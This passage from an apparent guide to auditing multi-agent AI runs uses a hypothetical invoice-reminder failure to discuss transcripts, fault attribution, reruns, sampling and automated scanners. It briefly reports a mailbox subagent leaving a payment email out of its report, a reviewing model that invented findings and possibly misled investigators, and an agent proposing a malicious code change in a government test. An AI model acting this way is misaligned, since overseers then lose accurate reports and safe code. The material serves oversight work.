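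The outside researchers also checked how complete the transcripts were, using a method a small firm could copy. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on their message board. The invoice owner could pick emails from the mail server's list and look for the tool call that sent each one.

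### The invoice run with a full record

The harness's storage contains three sessions between 02:00 and 02:05. The links between them show that the scheduled agent is the parent of the mailbox and bank subagents. The mail server lists three messages, each matching a call to the email tool, so the log isn't missing any emails. The bank's website shows that €1,150 from Birch Holdings arrived at 10:40 the day before the run, so the reminder was a mistake.

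The owner works backwards from the email to Birch. Before sending it, the scheduled agent had received two reports. The bank subagent wrote "No payment quotes invoice 1029, 1038 or 1041", and the mailbox subagent wrote "No customer disputes an invoice". Neither report mentions a payment from Birch, so the scheduled agent didn't overlook one there.

The saved bank export includes the payment from Birch Holdings, so the file wasn't stale. The payment has no invoice number. The bank subagent's instruction was "List payments that quote the number of an open invoice." It searched for the three numbers, found none and reported that. It followed the scheduled agent's instruction, which was too narrow to catch this payment.

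The mailbox session contains a second fault. The scheduled agent had asked for "any message about payment from customers with open invoices". The subagent opened Birch's email from 09:12, which contained the words "paid this morning", but left it out of its report.

The owner should broaden the bank subagent's instruction and have the mailbox subagent quote every relevant message instead of summarizing them all in one sentence.

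Researchers who study failures in groups of agents usually look for a single cause, but they define it differently. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Correcting either fault would probably have prevented the reminder. The scheduled agent wrote both instructions before either subagent reported, so the narrow instruction came first and is the root cause under this definition.

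*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. The scheduled agent could have opened the bank export itself at any time before 02:04:12, so the failure became inevitable only when it sent the email. Under both definitions, the failure step belongs to the scheduled agent, though the step differs, and neither definition covers the mailbox subagent's omission.

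### The same run without the delegation text

Suppose the firm has no readable copy of either instruction. The owner can still establish that the reminder was wrong, that the export contained the payment and that neither report mentioned it, but can't compare what the subagents did with what the scheduled agent asked them to do.

| Rule | Verdict with the full record | Verdict without the delegation text |
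| --- | --- | --- |
| No reminder goes to a customer whose payment is in the bank export | Violated | Violated |
| The scheduled agent asks for every payment that could settle an open invoice | Violated | Undecidable |
| The bank subagent follows its instruction | Complied | Undecidable |
| The mailbox subagent follows its instruction | Violated | Undecidable |
| The scheduled agent takes both reports into account | Complied | Complied |

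A person has to judge whether a subagent followed its instruction. If the instruction is missing from the record, they can't make that judgement, just as a program can't check a rule when the information it needs is missing.

As with Codex's encrypted messages, the bank subagent's searches could have resulted from either a narrow instruction or a broad one that the subagent followed badly. The owner should record "undecidable, no delegation text" rather than treat the likelier explanation as a finding.

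The owner can still act when the verdict is "undecidable". An ordinary program that matched payments to invoices by amount would have caught Birch's €1,150, whichever agent was at fault.

### Replaying the run

Replaying a run can help test an explanation of the agent's behavior. The simplest kind of replay is a playback, in which a program steps through the stored messages and tool results without calling the model. A playback is the same every time and shows what the agent had read by any given point in the run, but it can't show how the agent would have responded to a different instruction.

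That requires a rerun, which sends the stored messages to the model again up to a chosen point and lets it continue from there. A rerun may differ from the original for several reasons:

- Models usually choose each word partly at random.
- The provider may have changed or withdrawn the model.
- The mailbox now contains the bookkeeper's complaint, and the bank may have overwritten the export.
- The model's hidden reasoning or an encrypted compaction summary may be missing from the firm's copy.
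- Subagents that run at the same time may finish in a different order.

A model can grade the same transcript differently from one run to the next. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 grade a set of transcripts more than once. Agreement between runs was 0.74, where 1 is perfect, which they considered high but far from exact.

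A rerun should never have access to the real email tool, or Birch might get a second reminder. The harness should return the stored result of each call instead. If the agent makes a call it didn't make the first time, there is no stored result, so the owner also needs saved copies of the mailbox and the export.

One rerun is weak evidence because the next might turn out differently. Suppose the owner runs the bank subagent 20 times with the narrow instruction and 20 times with a broad one. If it reports the payment from Birch Holdings once with the narrow instruction and 17 times with the broad one, the broad instruction probably fixes the problem.

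Reruns can also help when the delegation text is missing. The owner could rerun the task with a narrow instruction and with a broad one, and count how often each leads to the searches in the record. If the narrow instruction reproduces them in 19 of 20 reruns and the broad one in 4 of 20, those searches are nearly five times as likely under the narrow instruction. This would help the owner decide what to fix first, but the owner still couldn't reach a verdict, because the real instruction might have differed from both.

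### How many runs to read

A single complaint doesn't show how often the job goes wrong. To estimate that, the owner has to read runs that nobody complained about. If a share *p* of runs is faulty and the owner reads *n* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one faulty run is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 1 percent of runs are faulty, this gives:

| Runs read | Probability of finding at least one faulty run |
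| --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39% |
| 100 | about 63% |
| 300 | about 95% |

The owner can also use a clean sample to estimate how high the fault rate could be. If *n* runs contain no fault, the 95 percent upper bound on the fault rate is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For large samples this is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is therefore about 6 percent after 50 clean runs and about 1 percent after 300.

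The invoice job runs only 365 times a year, so reading 300 runs would mean reading most of them. When a sample is a large share of the total, the formula slightly understates the chance of finding a fault. If 4 of the 365 runs are faulty, reading 50 different runs has about a 45 percent chance of finding at least one, while the formula gives 42 percent.

These figures depend on three assumptions: the owner picks runs at random, one run's fault doesn't make another's more likely, and the fault rate stays the same. A change of model can break the last two by making every run faulty for a week. After such a change, the owner should start a new sample, because earlier clean runs are weak evidence about the new model.

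The figures also hold only if the reader recognizes every fault. Mohl and colleagues calculated how many clean transcripts it takes to rule out a fault rate above 5 percent. A reader who catches every fault needs about 60, a person who catches 80 percent needs about 75, and an automated reader that catches half needs about 120. These numbers apply only if someone checks each suspected fault and discards the false alarms. If 1 percent of runs are faulty, a reader who catches half of the faults has only about a 78 percent chance of finding at least one in 300 runs.

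Random sampling is a poor way to find rare, serious actions. Suppose one run in 10,000 sends a payment to the wrong account. The owner would need about 30,000 clean runs to show that the rate was no higher than that, and a single wrong payment could be very expensive. The harness can list every payment, deletion and outgoing email by tool name, so someone can read all of them. The invoice job would send about 1,100 reminders a year at three a night, and a program could compare each one with the bank's records.

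After a serious event, it also makes sense to read every related run. When an agent in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) proposed a malicious change to a real software project, the institute stopped the related tests and reviewed the full set of runs, using both automated scanning and manual analysis by experts.

### Letting a model read first

An automated scanner typically gives a model one transcript and asks a specific question about it. Inspect Scout, which Meridian Labs developed with UK AISI, is an open-source library for building such scanners. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for using it and points out common mistakes. Transect, another open-source tool from UK AISI, helps people follow an agent's work, choose what to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript.

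A model's accuracy in checking an agent's work depends heavily on the question it is given. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a model judged whether answers to data-analysis questions matched known correct answers. Mohl and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find flaws in tests of AI agents, such as tasks that an agent could pass by guessing, and compared the results with human judgements.

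Finding the cause of a failure is harder. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used Who&When, a 2025 collection of failed runs in which people had marked the agent and step responsible. In one version of the test, a model screened the runs directly.

| What the model had to find | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Whether an answer matched the known correct one | Agreed with people in 419 of 450 cases (93%) |
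| Tasks that an agent could pass by guessing | GPT-5.4 caught 93%, Sonnet 4.6 caught 44% |
| Broken tools that made a test unfair | GPT-5.4 caught 74%, Sonnet 4.6 caught 17% |
| The agent that caused a failure | Correct in 53% of hand-crafted cases and 42% of automatically generated ones |
| The step that caused it | Correct in 19% and 29% |

A model can judge answers well when it has the right answer to compare with, but even then it passed 22 wrong answers and rejected 9 correct ones. Broken tools were harder to judge because commands often fail in these tests, and the model needed to know which failures the designers intended.

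*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than naming the step, because one agent may write many steps. But the agent's name often isn't enough to fix the problem. If a model correctly blamed the scheduled agent for the reminder to Birch, the owner still wouldn't know whether that agent had written a bad instruction or overlooked a line in a report.

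False alarms are a problem too, especially when faults are rare. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 11 percent of the transcripts that had no broken-tool problem. Suppose a scanner with the same error rates read 1,000 runs, of which 10 were faulty. It would flag about 7 of the faulty runs and 109 of the good ones, so only about one flag in 16 would be correct. A person would then read 116 runs instead of 1,000, which could save a lot of time, but they would miss about three faulty runs.

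METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to rely on a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them. They used an estimated $400,000 worth of free credits in six days. The model sometimes made serious mistakes. It initially missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the agent's point of view, which could make deceptive behavior seem more innocent.

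These errors were hard to catch because the model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators also couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them, since GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models under investigation. They believed a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

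A firm can reduce these risks by using the reviewing model to choose what a person reads. The model should quote the passage behind each flag, and a person should read that passage in the transcript. It may help to use a model from a different company than the agent's, because the same model could repeat its own mistake. The reviewing model shouldn't have tools that can send messages or change files, in case a transcript contains instructions meant to manipulate it.

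People should also read some of the runs that the scanner passed, to find out what it missed. Mohl and colleagues aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test. They then adjusted the results because flagged transcripts made up a larger share of this sample than of the full set. A small firm could do something similar each month with far fewer runs.

### When only the final text survives

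Sometimes the logs are gone and an auditor has only a document that several agents wrote. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this situation with the method mentioned earlier, which uses secret keys to mark each agent's choice of words. A program moves along the text, measures how well each short stretch fits each agent's pattern, and marks a boundary where the best match changes.

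They tested the method on conversations between agents in three arrangements. In a chain, each agent passes work to the next. In a star, one agent coordinates the others, and in a tree, agents delegate through several layers. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues report the results for groups of four to six agents:

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Share of tokens assigned to the right agent | 82–87% |
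| Overlap between the recovered passages and the real ones, where 1 is perfect | 0.81–0.84 |
| Similarity between the recovered and real patterns of which agent followed which, where 1 is perfect | 0.91–0.95 |

A separate test used failed runs from Who&When. The researchers removed the agents' names, used the method to reconstruct which agent had written what, and then tried to identify the agent responsible for the failure. They were right in 21.5 to 24.5 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 4.2 percent for other methods. This is still a poor basis for assigning blame, since a random guess in a run with four agents would be right 25 percent of the time.

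The method has to change the model's word probabilities as the model writes, so a firm that uses a model through OpenAI's or Anthropic's service probably couldn't add it. The method also can't check whether a run followed a rule or repair a record that someone has altered.

For the invoice run, the method could at most confirm that the scheduled agent wrote the email to Birch, which the owner already knows from the tool call.
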